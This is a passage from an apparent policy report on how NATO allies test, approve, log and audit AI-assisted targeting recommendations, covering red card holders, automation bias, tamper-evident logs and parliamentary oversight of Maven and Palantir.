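Two international declarations set common expectations but are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It commits them to take steps such as legal reviews, to put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and to test AI rigorously for well-defined purposes throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or is continuously updated, they should also ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

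That last commitment directly addresses the problem with weekly updates. But the declaration lets each state decide how to carry it out, and does not require any state to show the results to an ally.

The United States announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed a text on human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. The text also encourages states to share information about their national oversight, where security allows. The United States, NATO's largest military power, did not endorse it, though its close allies Britain, France and Germany did.

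### When one ally relies on another's test

Suppose an ally tests a model on 1,000 photographs of launchers, 900 taken in desert and 100 in forest. The model finds 810 of the desert launchers and 60 of the forest launchers, or 87% overall. The ally honestly reports the 87% figure, and a second ally decides to use the model in a forested region. The second ally can expect the model to find only 60% of the launchers there, if the forest resembles the one in the photographs.

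Then the supplier issues an update that finds 855 launchers in the desert and 40 in the forest, so the overall score rises to 89.5%. Everyone who sees that figure has reason to install the update, but the second ally's model now misses 60% of the launchers in forest, up from 40%.

If the system misses a launcher that then shoots down an aircraft, each party can point to a check. The first ally tested the earlier version, the supplier improved the system's average performance, and the second ally relied on a favourable report. An update can just as easily increase false alarms, and civilians would then be the ones harmed.

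The second ally could have protected itself with a small test of its own. If it runs the new version on 300 photographs of ordinary trucks from the region and gets no false alarms, it can be about 95% confident that the model wrongly flags fewer than 1% of such trucks. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms in 300 photographs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The photographs must be a fair sample of local conditions, so they can't all come from one sunny afternoon. Once analysts have labelled them, a computer can repeat the test after every update.

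Allies may refuse to share such photographs because they reveal what their satellites can detect. They could keep their test sets secret, test each new version themselves and exchange only the scores, broken down by terrain and type of vehicle. Keeping the photographs secret would also prevent a supplier from training the model to pass the tests. NATO could collect the scores before approving an update for its own instance. Its 2026 digital strategy already makes interoperability rules mandatory for countries that join its shared networks, and the alliance could require test reports in the same way.

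This works only if the allies test the version they use. NATO controls the updates to its instance, and Polish staff will install the updates to Saturn, so both can wait for test results before updating. The American forces beside them may already be using a newer model. Under the 30-day target, US forces could replace a model before an ally finished a three-month test of it. The White House memorandum requires federal approval before a company materially changes an AI system that US forces depend on, but it does not require anyone to tell the allies.

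Legal reviews are harder to reuse than test scores because the allies have different legal obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check a new means of warfare against all the international law that binds that state. The Protocol also contains, for example, the presumption of civilian use that the United States rejected in NATO's targeting doctrine. A German reviewer would therefore need to know what the software does with a building it cannot classify and whether the screen makes that doubt clear, while an American reviewer could approve the same software without this information.

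## Who decides on a strike when software proposes it

Even after software has passed a test or a legal review for general use, a commander must still approve each strike it proposes. In a coalition, the country whose aircraft will carry out the strike often must approve it too.

### The chain of authority

NATO's governments delegate the power to approve strikes to commanders, with limits at each level. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, the North Atlantic Council decides which categories of target an operation may attack and how much civilian harm it may cause. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) passes these limits to the joint force commander, who can approve strikes within them and delegate some of that authority to the air, land and sea commanders. When aircraft support troops on the ground, the authority can extend down to the controller who clears the pilot to release a bomb.

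If the suspected launcher stood beside a clinic, staff might expect more civilian harm than the joint commander is authorized to accept. The proposal would then go to SHAPE, where SACEUR could approve it, reject it or refer it to the Council. Software can prepare the file in seconds, but the launcher may drive away while the commander waits for an answer.

Delays like this create pressure to delegate. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, argues that mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes in a large war. British ministers became used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the campaigns against terrorism, when staff could plan for weeks. Ministers could not stay that involved with hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications. Yet they would still bear the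 political consequences, so a minister might have to explain to parliament a strike that a major had approved.

Lawyers advise on these decisions but do not make them, as Durhin (2021) notes in a presentation on NATO's legal advisers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, lawyers were locked out of the rooms where American officers chose targets in Vietnam. At the air operations centre in Qatar, American and allied lawyers have worked on targets together around the clock. Durhin lists advisers' dual roles as a challenge. The same lawyer may have to tell a NATO commander that a strike is lawful and then tell their own government that it breaches a national caveat.

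### How red card holders work

For *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (2019), Jacobsen and Saugmann interviewed members of Danish red card holder teams. In the air campaigns the paper describes, an American headquarters assigned targets to jets from several countries, but a jet could strike only after its own country's team had approved the target. A state that contributes a jet now sends such a team with it.

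According to Utrecht University's summary of the article, the team asks whether it may strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. A parliament might have authorised strikes on only one side of a border. A government might not want to bomb a village during peace talks, or its jets might carry only bombs that are too large. A refusal therefore does not mean the strike would be unlawful.

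NATO removed the term "red card holder" from its doctrine in 2021 but kept the function, which it calls the national approval authority. This official works with legal, policy and targeting advisers at SHAPE or the joint headquarters, and refers any target beyond their government's limits to the capital. NATO asks governments to say well in advance which targets they consider sensitive, so that planners can allow time for the referral.

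A country's veto covers only its own participation, so the coalition can give the target to another ally's aircraft. That is reasonable if the first country refused because its mandate doesn't let it strike across a border. If its team refused because it had seen children beside the target, reassigning the strike would be dangerous. Software that records only "refused" and then proposes the next available aircraft would treat both cases alike. The record should at least show whether the country refused because of a national rule or a doubt about the target, and a doubt should pause the strike for everyone.

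The procedure also has gaps. NATO's targeting doctrine does not apply to close combat and does not limit self-defence, so troops under fire need not wait for a red card holder. Units can also lose contact with headquarters, and Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, wants front-line units to be able to find and attack targets when that happens. In Hart's example, a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish ground troops share data directly. Without contact, a red card holder at headquarters could not stop the group's strike. Each government would have to give its forces rules in advance, including what to do when the rules do not settle the case.

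### Why allies looking at the same screen can disagree

Each NATO member interprets the law of war for itself, so officers from two countries can follow their national rules correctly and still reach different decisions about the same proposed strike. NATO's targeting guidance can be stricter than the law of war, but never more permissive.

One reason coalition partners may judge the same evidence differently is that they are bound by different treaties. If a military radio signal comes from a farmhouse, and nobody knows whether soldiers or a family live there, an officer bound by Additional Protocol I must presume that the house is civilian. An American officer, who is not bound by the protocol, might find the same evidence sufficient for a strike.

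NATO's doctrine says a hospital with an enemy command post in its basement keeps its protected status as long as it treats patients. The United States rejects this passage because an enemy could then shield a command post by keeping a ward open. Germany objected to a different part of the doctrine, the definition of "dual-use" sites, which serve both military and civilian purposes, because Germany considers such a site a valid military objective by definition. Even an attack on a valid military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

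Rules of engagement add limits that the law does not require. One government might let its pilots attack any approved air-defence system, while another might let its pilots attack only systems that threaten its own forces.

Governments also accept different levels of civilian risk. If staff expect a strike to kill two civilians, an officer who may approve only strikes with no expected civilian deaths must seek approval from home, while a colleague with a limit of five can decide at once. That limit does not make the strike lawful, and the colleague must still refuse if two deaths would be excessive compared with the military value of destroying one launcher. Both officers would normally rely on an estimate of civilian deaths made with the American method, which NATO has adopted. The weapons data behind the estimate may not be available to every ally, so one of the officers might be unable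 to check it.

These differences make it hard to build the rules into shared software. NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing a project called Next Generation Targeting, which would feed rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" into an automated system. A coalition would need a separate set of rules for each country. Software can apply a limit of five expected deaths, but whether two deaths are excessive depends on what the strike would achieve, and a person has to judge that.

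### Evidence on automation bias

Reviewers with automation bias approve too many proposed strikes. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or trusting software too little. Researchers have found that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how both tendencies vary with people's knowledge of AI. They ran a preregistered identification experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, varying whether the advice came from a human or an AI and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

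Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected the results.

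If officers behave the same way, a short course on Maven could make some of them worse reviewers. This is a concern for NATO, whose staff are still fairly new to the software. Commanders should also be careful how they introduce it, because praising it could change how closely staff check its proposals.

The experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a headquarters. Its participants were members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. Officers have more training and work in teams, which should help them catch errors, but they are also tired and under pressure from superiors who want targets. Algorithm aversion can also kill civilians, if an officer dismisses a correct warning that they are in a building.

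Reviewers who approve most proposals may still be checking them carefully. If 950 of 1,000 proposals are correct, good reviewers should approve about 95% of them. A better test than the approval rate is to insert 50 proposals known to be false into an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. Rejecting 40 would show that the check works fairly well, while rejecting only three would show that it is close to a formality.

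### What the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measured

Probasco compares how the 18th Airborne Corps' small targeting cell performed in exercises with how its much larger predecessor performed in the Iraq war. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Probasco deliberately omits details of how the corps uses the system, and does not report how many targets each cell handled or how many it got wrong.

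General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. Efficiency is a sensible goal for a commander, but a targeting cell can become more efficient without becoming more accurate.

Much of the saving probably came from work that nobody would miss. Drew Cukor estimated that analysis took up only 3% of staff time. On that rough basis, if software took over all the gathering for 2,000 people, the remaining analysis would still occupy 60. To manage with 20, the corps would also have had to speed up the analysis or drop some of the older cell's other duties. The estimate may not fit that cell, but it shows why the headline figure isn't enough to tell whether anyone sacrificed careful checking.

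NATO's Next Generation Targeting project aims to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and cut the time from information to decision by more than half. Allied Command Transformation says the project can help smaller staffs validate more targets, with human judgement as the "ultimate authority". But a reviewer who sees only the final 1,000 has no say over how the software chose them from the original 10,000.

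### A time budget for 1,000 proposals

Ten reviewers working without a break for 24 hours can spend 14.4 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals. That number of proposals is realistic, since AFCEA notes that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Nobody can work like that for long. If each of the ten reviewers works one eight-hour shift a day, the time falls to 4.8 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. All of these figures assume ten reviewers.

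| Rate | Targets a day | Time each, working nonstop | Time each, with eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NATO in Libya, 2011** | About 25 | 9.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| **US forces in Iran, 38-day average** | About 342 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| **Worked example** | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| **One European general's goal** | 3,000 | 4.8 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The Libyan figure comes from Hart, who says NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day. The Iranian average comes from Klare's report of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Tollast and colleagues report the general's goal. The first two rows count targets that forces attacked or handled. Reviewers would also have to spend time on proposals they rejected, so they would have less time for each proposal.

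The reviewers may not spend the same time on every case. They could spend eight minutes on each of 900 simple cases and 72 minutes on each of the 100 hardest, for the same total of 14,400 minutes. This is much better than treating every case alike, if someone sorts the cases correctly. A water tanker that the software labels as a launcher with high confidence would probably end up in the eight-minute group.

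If careful reviews took 20 minutes on average, ten reviewers working around the clock could finish only 720 of 1,000 strike proposals in a day. The commander would have to let the other 280 wait, find more reviewers or accept shorter checks, the easiest of the three in a battle.

Even when a military strikes many targets in a day, it may have checked them carefully. Tollast and colleagues say the opening strikes on Iran, reportedly nearly 900 in 12 hours, depended on data collected over decades. Reviewers can examine a bunker for weeks before a war and then need only check what has changed, but they cannot do this with a moving launcher. The danger with the bunker is that someone treats the old review as current and skips the final check.

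### How speed can protect troops and civilians

Slow decisions also kill people, since every minute of delay gives enemy artillery shelling a town time to fire again. Hart argues that some tactical targets require a response faster than human decision-making allows, and that NATO needs to increase its capacity more than tenfold without hiring more targeting staff. Hart advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, but the problem would exist whoever supplied the software. American commanders make a similar case. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region during the war with Iran, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

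Civilians can benefit as well. A photograph that is two minutes old is a better guide to who is standing near a launcher than one from two hours ago. Software can also compare more weapons and times of attack than an officer could by hand, which may reveal a safer option. If it does the routine work, staff have more time to look for civilians.

In a coalition, a common picture can also show a pilot that the vehicles beside a bridge belong to an ally. Tollast and colleagues warn that without well-connected systems, allies could waste scarce missiles on a target that another country has already destroyed. One ally's system might even approve a strike on a site that another ally has identified as too dangerous for civilians. With a common picture, the ally planning the strike could receive that warning in time.

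These benefits depend on how commanders use the time they gain. If software cuts the preparation for a strike from an hour to ten minutes, staff could use some of the 50 minutes saved to check the target again, but a commander who is judged by the number of targets will use the time to prepare five more strikes.

### How approval can become a formality

Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that people will rely on the machine's output until approval becomes "a mere formality", according to Klare. Some critics already attribute the strike on the school in Minab to over-reliance, though US officials blamed human error.

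British plans show how human approval could become a formality without being abolished. The Digital Targeting Web is Britain's programme to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. Slides from an industry day in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. Software would handle ordinary cases and people would handle unusual ones. This works for problems the software can detect, such as two sensors that disagree, but fails when the software makes an error with high confidence, because nothing marks the case as an exception.

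Another principle on the slides was that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards inherently slow a process down. They are mostly right. A good program can search a list of protected sites faster than a person can, but a lawyer who doubts a target has to be able to stop the strike, and a principle that forbids any delay would prevent that.

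Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, because NATO's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules. A force slowed by safeguards may lose soldiers, but NATO's members still have their own legal duties, and careless strikes also waste ammunition on decoys.

Little public data exists on whether reviewers in recent wars made all the necessary checks, so outsiders can't say how often approval is already a formality. The time allotted for review can only show that a thorough review was impossible, since reviewers with plenty of time may still click "approve" without looking.

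### What a red card holder needs to see

Under NATO doctrine, national representatives should have access to any proposed or agreed target list or study at their level. This helps, but a list does not give them enough information to make an informed refusal. For the launcher in the wood, the red card holder would need to see the original photograph and radar signal, with their times and sources, as well as the map symbol the software made from them.

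The red card holder also needs to know how uncertain the identification is. The screen should show how often the model's alerts have been right in similar terrain, which other vehicles could have produced the signal, and whether two allies' reports are based on the same drone video. It should also indicate when an ally has withheld evidence, even if it can't reveal what the evidence is. The red card holder can then ask for more information or refuse the strike.

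To judge the civilian risk, the red card holder needs the expected number of deaths, the assumptions behind it, the date of the last check for civilians, and the planned weapon and time of attack. An estimate of two deaths might be based on the villagers being asleep at home, even though the strike is planned for market day. A change to any of this information after approval should require a new decision.

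Access to this evidence matters because a second approval adds little if it relies on the first. If a coalition reviewer and a red card holder each miss 20% of false proposals, and they make their mistakes independently, only 4% of false proposals pass both checks. If the red card holder sees only the reviewer's summary and accepts it, 20% still pass, because only one person has checked the strike even though two governments have approved it.

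Small countries may be unable to collect their own evidence. The Dutch, for example, relied on American intelligence before their 2015 strike on Hawija. Such countries can still assign an analyst to look for reasons why the proposal might be wrong, and may even have more time to do so than the coalition's reviewers. If a country's jets receive 50 of a day's 1,000 targets, a single red card desk staffed around the clock has almost 29 minutes for each. The headquarters has to send the file early enough for the desk to use that time. It must also treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise the country loses its veto whenever the desk is too busy to answer.

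## What must be recorded and who may inspect it

A red card holder needs the evidence for a strike in the minutes before it happens, but an investigator may need the same evidence two years later, after NATO has updated the software many times and the officers have moved to other posts. Whether the investigator can find out why the software proposed a water tanker as a target depends on what each system saved on the day of the strike and how many governments must approve access to the records.

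### What an adequate record contains

The table lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct a recommendation about the vehicle in the wood. The examples come from an invented strike.

| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Source data and its age** | Drone clip from 14:05, 19 minutes before approval | Was the evidence out of date? |
| **Labels** | "Releasable to NATO", and any later change | Could staff use the clip for this purpose? |
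| **Model and software version** | Detection model retrained two days earlier | Did an update cause the mistake? |
| **Settings** | Minimum score for an alert: 55% | Had someone lowered the minimum? |
| **Prompt and output** | The officer's question and the full reply | Did the question invite the answer? |
| **What the user saw** | A map symbol without the model's score | Did the officer know about the doubt? |
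| **Time spent** | Summary open for 50 seconds, clip never opened | Was a proper check possible? |
| **Changes** | "Possible launcher" became "launcher" at 14:16 | Who or what removed the doubt? |
| **Approval** | Name, authority and time | Who has to explain the decision? |

Software can easily save most of these items because it already handles them. Recording what the user saw is harder, because two officers with different roles or clearances can open the same nomination in Maven and see different evidence. A copy of the database would not show that one of them had no access to the clip, so the system has to save the screen or enough information to rebuild it.

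The time an officer spends with a nomination open is easy to record but easy to misread. An officer who had it open for five seconds cannot have studied it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. If commanders used these times to rank their staff, officers would soon learn to leave nominations open. Letting only investigators see individual times would remove much of that incentive.

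The log should also include the proposals that reviewers rejected, which are needed to work out how often a reviewer refuses. It should list the vehicles that the software considered and discarded, so that an investigator can tell whether the radar signal fitted another truck equally well.

Text and photographs take up little space, but video is expensive to keep. A drone that sends 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so 100 drones flying constantly would produce nearly 2,000 terabytes a year. A force could reasonably delete most of this after a month. But a report of civilian deaths can take longer than that to reach the military, so the system should automatically keep the footage from the hours around every strike.

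### Data lineage

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and how people or programs changed it. Each new item stores the identifiers of the items used to make it, along with the program, its version and the time. An investigator can then trace, for example, a nomination to the summary behind it, the summary to ten reports, and two of those reports to the same drone video.

Lineage is also useful before a strike. If an ally discovers that its drone reported the wrong coordinates for an hour, staff can use the lineage to find and withdraw every map and target nomination that relied on the faulty video.

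The audit trail has to continue when data moves between systems. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of NATO's Task Force Maven told SIGNAL Media that the task force combines data from NATO's joint targeting system, its intelligence software and a program for operations centres. If one of these gives an item a new number without storing the old one, the trail ends there. Lubecke also wants machines to exchange data directly, with people involved only when necessary. Nobody will remember such an exchange, so an investigator will depend entirely on the log.

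Lineage identifies the image and the version of the detection model that produced a vehicle's score, so an investigator can run the same model on that image and on similar ones. It does not explain why the model gave that score.

### Tamper-evident logs

An audit log is of little use if someone can quietly edit it after a bad strike. A common protection is to chain the entries together with hashes, the short fingerprints that also protect NATO's labels. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

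hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a simplified hash chain, the log records how many seconds each of three people spent on a nomination. Each hash is computed by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the seconds and keeping the last two digits, starting from a hash of zero. After the strike, someone changes the legal adviser's 8 seconds to 80.

| Person | Original seconds | Hash | Altered seconds | Hash |
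|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst** | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Legal adviser** | 8 | 73 | 80 | 45 |
| **Commander** | 60 | 71 | 60 | 75 |

The final hash should be 71, so anyone who wrote that number down can tell that the log has changed. A forger could defeat this toy hash by entering 108 seconds instead of 80, which produces 71 again. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find a matching forgery.

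An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, NATO could send the latest hash to all 32 members every hour, so that anyone who rewrote yesterday's log would also have to change every member's copies of the hashes. Each hash takes up 32 bytes and, if the entries include random numbers, reveals nothing useful about their contents.

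Chained hashes reveal a change but don't restore the original, so the owner also needs a backup. The hashes also don't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, and they cannot cover a telephone call that nobody logged.

### Why a language model may not repeat its answer

An investigator who lacks the original output might ask the language model the same question again. The answer may differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

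A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "launcher" has a 70% chance and "tanker" 30%, a summary that originally contained "launcher" has a 30% chance of containing "tanker" on the next run.

Operators can set the software to always choose the most probable word, but small differences in its calculations can remain. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from an idle one. When two words are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one is chosen, and this can change the rest of the text because each word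 depends on the earlier ones.

By the time of a rerun, the supplier may also have updated the model, or NATO may have changed the standing instructions that users don't see. The documents may have changed too. If an analyst corrected "launcher" to "water tanker" after the strike, a rerun would draw on the correction and produce an accurate summary, and investigators could wrongly clear the software.

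The system therefore has to save the original output. Rerunning the model with the original documents and settings is still worthwhile. If "tanker" appears in 30 of 100 runs, the investigator learns that the model's answer was far from certain, which the officer could not have known from a single reply. NATO can make reruns possible for models it has downloaded by keeping a copy of each version. For a model on a supplier's servers, NATO would depend on the supplier to keep the old version available.

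Saved prompts and outputs would also help settle a dispute about how language models were used in the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Katrina Manson describes a smaller, supporting role for language models. The two accounts may differ only in how they use the word "generate", but outsiders cannot check whether that is the case.

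### Who holds the record of a strike by three states

Suppose a Norwegian drone films the vehicle in the wood, a Polish analyst at a NATO headquarters nominates it as a target, and a Danish jet destroys it, but it turns out to have been a farmer's water tanker.

- **14:05:** The drone finishes ten minutes of filming. Norway gives NATO a 20-second clip and keeps the rest, in which a man fills a trough from a hose on the vehicle.
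- **14:11:** NATO's Maven matches the clip to a radar signal and labels the vehicle "possible launcher", with a score of 62%.
- **14:16:** A language model writes a summary that calls it a "launcher".
- **14:18:** The analyst reads the summary for 50 seconds and nominates the vehicle without opening the clip.
- **14:24:** The NATO commander and the Danish red card holder approve the strike.
- **14:32:** The jet hits the vehicle.

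| Holder | Part of the record | What it reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | The full video and the reason for choosing the clip | The vehicle carried water |
| **NATO** | The clip, score, model version, summary and users' actions | The word "possible" disappeared at 14:16 |
| **Poland** | The analyst's training file and messages on Polish systems | Whether anyone had taught the analyst to check the sources |
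| **Denmark** | The red card file, cockpit video and weapon data | The pilot hit the approved coordinates |
| **The software's suppliers** | Design documents, test results and known faults | Whether earlier summaries had dropped such words |

A Danish inquiry could honestly conclude that the pilot and the red card holder had followed their procedures. A NATO review could find the missing word and blame the analyst for not opening the clip. But the clip doesn't show the hose, so opening it might not have prevented the strike. The strongest evidence that the vehicle was civilian is in the Norwegian archive, and Norwegian officials may have no reason to look there unless someone tells them their clip led to the strike.

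### What each inspector can demand

No single inspector has a right to all five parts of this record. The table gives the general position, though national laws differ.

| Inspector | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **NATO's auditors** | Spending and performance of NATO bodies | No mandate to judge whether a strike was lawful |
| **National audit office** | Its own government's spending and programmes | Needs consent for an ally's secrets |
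| **US inspector general** | People and materials in its own department | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| **Defence committee** | Ministers' answers and sometimes secret briefings | Ministers can withhold details |
| **Court** | Evidence relevant to the case before it | Secrecy rules and NATO's immunities |

The North Atlantic Council appoints the six members of the International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN) for a single four-year term, and they answer only to the Council. According to IBAN's *Strategic Plan 2025* (2024), the board audits accounts and checks whether NATO's activities are effective, efficient and economical. It can also send the Council a special report on any relevant matter at any time. It could therefore ask whether Maven's logs are good enough for an investigation, but it could not rule on a strike.

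The board has few people for such work. NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) gives a vacancy rate of 39% for auditor posts at the end of 2024, which would leave about 17 of the 28 posts filled. That year, the auditors' work covered more than €9 billion of spending, and they produced one performance audit. The board plans to hire a specialist in communications and information systems, whom it would need to audit Maven.

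Such an audit could start with the number of users. In its *Annual Report 2025*, NCIA expected the finished system to support over 1,000 users across Allied Command Operations, while Colonel David says it has more than 10,000. Both figures could be right if the smaller one was a minimum or if many people have accounts they rarely use. The report covers Maven's acceptance tests and delivery dates but does not describe Maven's logs.

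The Council, through which member governments run NATO, also decides when the public can read IBAN's criticism of the alliance. IBAN normally publishes its unclassified audits after the Council approves them. It submitted its 2024 activity report in July 2025, and the Council approved its release on 16 December under a procedure that treats silence as consent.

National auditors can examine their own ministries in more depth, but originator control still applies to the intelligence they find there. A Danish auditor with the highest clearance would need Norway's consent to see the full drone video. Similar limits affect even routine financial audits. IAMD COE's *Technical Specifications* (2024), a tender from a centre for air and missile defence, states that bidders may have to read some documents on site because they are classified or their release is restricted.

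A court can sometimes order a government to produce evidence that the government would refuse to give a member of parliament. But judges may accept that a secret is too sensitive to disclose, or examine it without showing it to the victims. NATO's logs are further protected by the 1952 Paris Protocol, which makes the archives of an allied headquarters inviolable unless the headquarters waives that immunity. A Danish judge could therefore require the Danish ministry to explain the strike, but might still have to ask SHAPE for the log that shows when the word "possible" was dropped.

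### What American inspectors found

The Department of War's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal Pentagon watchdog that also reports to Congress, has unusually strong access. Its memorandum *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) cites a law that entitles the office to the personnel and materials it considers necessary.

The office used this access to examine Maven together with the inspector general of NGA, the agency that runs Maven's imagery work. The full report of 10 February 2026 is classified, but NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) contains a short public summary. The inspectors found that NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into use, but found no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. They recommended that the agency write one down.

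This finding concerns management, not the accuracy of target proposals, but an investigator may still need to know why the agency improved one model and not another. An earlier inspection found a similar gap. MeriTalk reports that the Project Maven team had monitored its contracts successfully but failed to document how.

The Department of War OIG's official web entry for the same report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, withholds the text of the recommendation as classified, although the NGA inspector had published a summary of it. In June the Pentagon's inspectors announced that they would check whether officials had acted on the recommendation. In May they had announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, runs its targeting cycle.

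Inspectors cannot force a department to follow their advice. The Department of War OIG (2026) found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a data platform for tracking civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on the problem. The inspectors recommended a plan to ensure compliance with federal law, but the under secretary responsible did not agree that one was necessary, and the recommendation remained unresolved. Just Security reports doubts about the office's political independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general.

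Britain has a similar gap. A defence ministry review found that adequate systems to track and investigate civilian harm did not exist, had fallen into disuse or did not suit modern warfare, according to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*. Airwars (2026) reports that the ministry will publish only a summary of the underlying study. Without adequate tracking, even a perfect software log is of limited use, because the military has to learn that a strike may have harmed someone before it knows which log to open.

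### What parliaments asked and what ministers told them

Dutch members of parliament have been among the most persistent in asking about these systems. In September 2025, Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, refused to name the defence units that use Palantir's software, but confirmed that Dutch forces use it to work with NATO allies during operations (Tuinman, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

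In May 2026, senators asked what a Dutch trial of Maven involved and how the government would protect privacy and democratic control. The defence minister and the new state secretary replied that operational security prevented them from describing the trial (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk, 2026, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*). They said the trial would comply with the law, including data-protection rules, but did not explain how democratic control would work. They also treated the contents of defence contracts as commercially confidential. They offered secret briefings or annexes where necessary.

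Continued questioning brought some results. On 9 June, Boswijk told the lower house in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026* (2026) that the forces used Palantir in specific, limited places. Ten days later, in *Beantwoording tweede inbreng schriftelijke vragen over het Defensiematerieel begrotingsfonds* (2026), Boswijk and the defence minister acknowledged to the senators that they had not fully answered every question in the previous round.

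The Dutch defence ministry gave a fuller account on 29 June in its letter *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). According to an internal ministry note, the letter was written in response to a question about a news report that Palantir could access secret defence data. The ministry promises that only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality can enter the network, that the data stays in the Netherlands, and that those employees see only metadata, which it defines as catalogue information, lineage data and usage statistics.

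Those limits protect the drone video, but lineage and usage data are also sensitive. They can reveal which sources an army relies on and when its staff suddenly take an interest in an area. An investigator would also need this data. Palantir's screened employees can therefore see information about the system's use that the ministry has not shown the public. On 2 July, Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Dassen* that the government end all use of Palantir within two years, and noted that Dutch forces also use its software within NATO.

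In Germany, the opposition party Die Linke asked the government about AI targeting systems in Israel and the legal checks on such software. Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026) contains the reply. The government said it knew that Israeli forces used AI alongside manual analysis but had no further details. It had no information of its own on German companies' involvement because it did not collect such data systematically. It added that neither the United Nations nor the European Union has a mechanism for a final review of these systems under humanitarian law.

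Officials who refuse to disclose information because it is secret can still share it in a secret briefing, but they can't share data they don't have. If the German government wants to know which German companies support a foreign targeting system, it first has to require companies to report that support.

British MPs focused on the contract with Palantir, worth about £240 million. UK Parliament's *Government contract with Palantir Technologies* (2026), a motion with 37 signatures, accepted that the law might allow a purchase without competition but questioned how ministers had reached the decision. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that the ministry needed to keep critical capabilities running (Pollard, 4 March). In June, another minister told the House of Lords that officials had found no other platform that met the ministry's needs.

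When asked which projects involve Palantir, Pollard (2026) said individual teams decide where to use the software and the ministry does not routinely publish a list. Pollard also declined to say whether the ministry had a plan in case the contracts ended, calling that hypothetical. Ministers in both houses said contractual controls keep the data under British authority. Without seeing the relevant clauses, members cannot tell whether those controls also give an investigator access to old software versions or to the supplier's engineers.

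Secret briefings let committee members ask about error rates without helping an enemy. But members may not be able to show the answers to an independent engineer, or tell voters if they found the answers unconvincing. A committee with its own security-cleared technical staff would be better able to judge the answers.

### Joint audits

Auditors already have a basis for working together. NATO reports that in May 2026, representatives of audit institutions from 27 of its 32 members met IBAN and discussed how to audit classified programmes and how AI affects oversight. That week, the National Audit Office of Lithuania signed a memorandum with IBAN that permits cooperative audits if both sides specifically consent, according to its *National Audit Office is strengthening its cooperation with NATO auditors* (2026). The Accountant reports that IBAN has also signed memoranda with the audit institutions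 of Belgium, Türkiye and the Netherlands.

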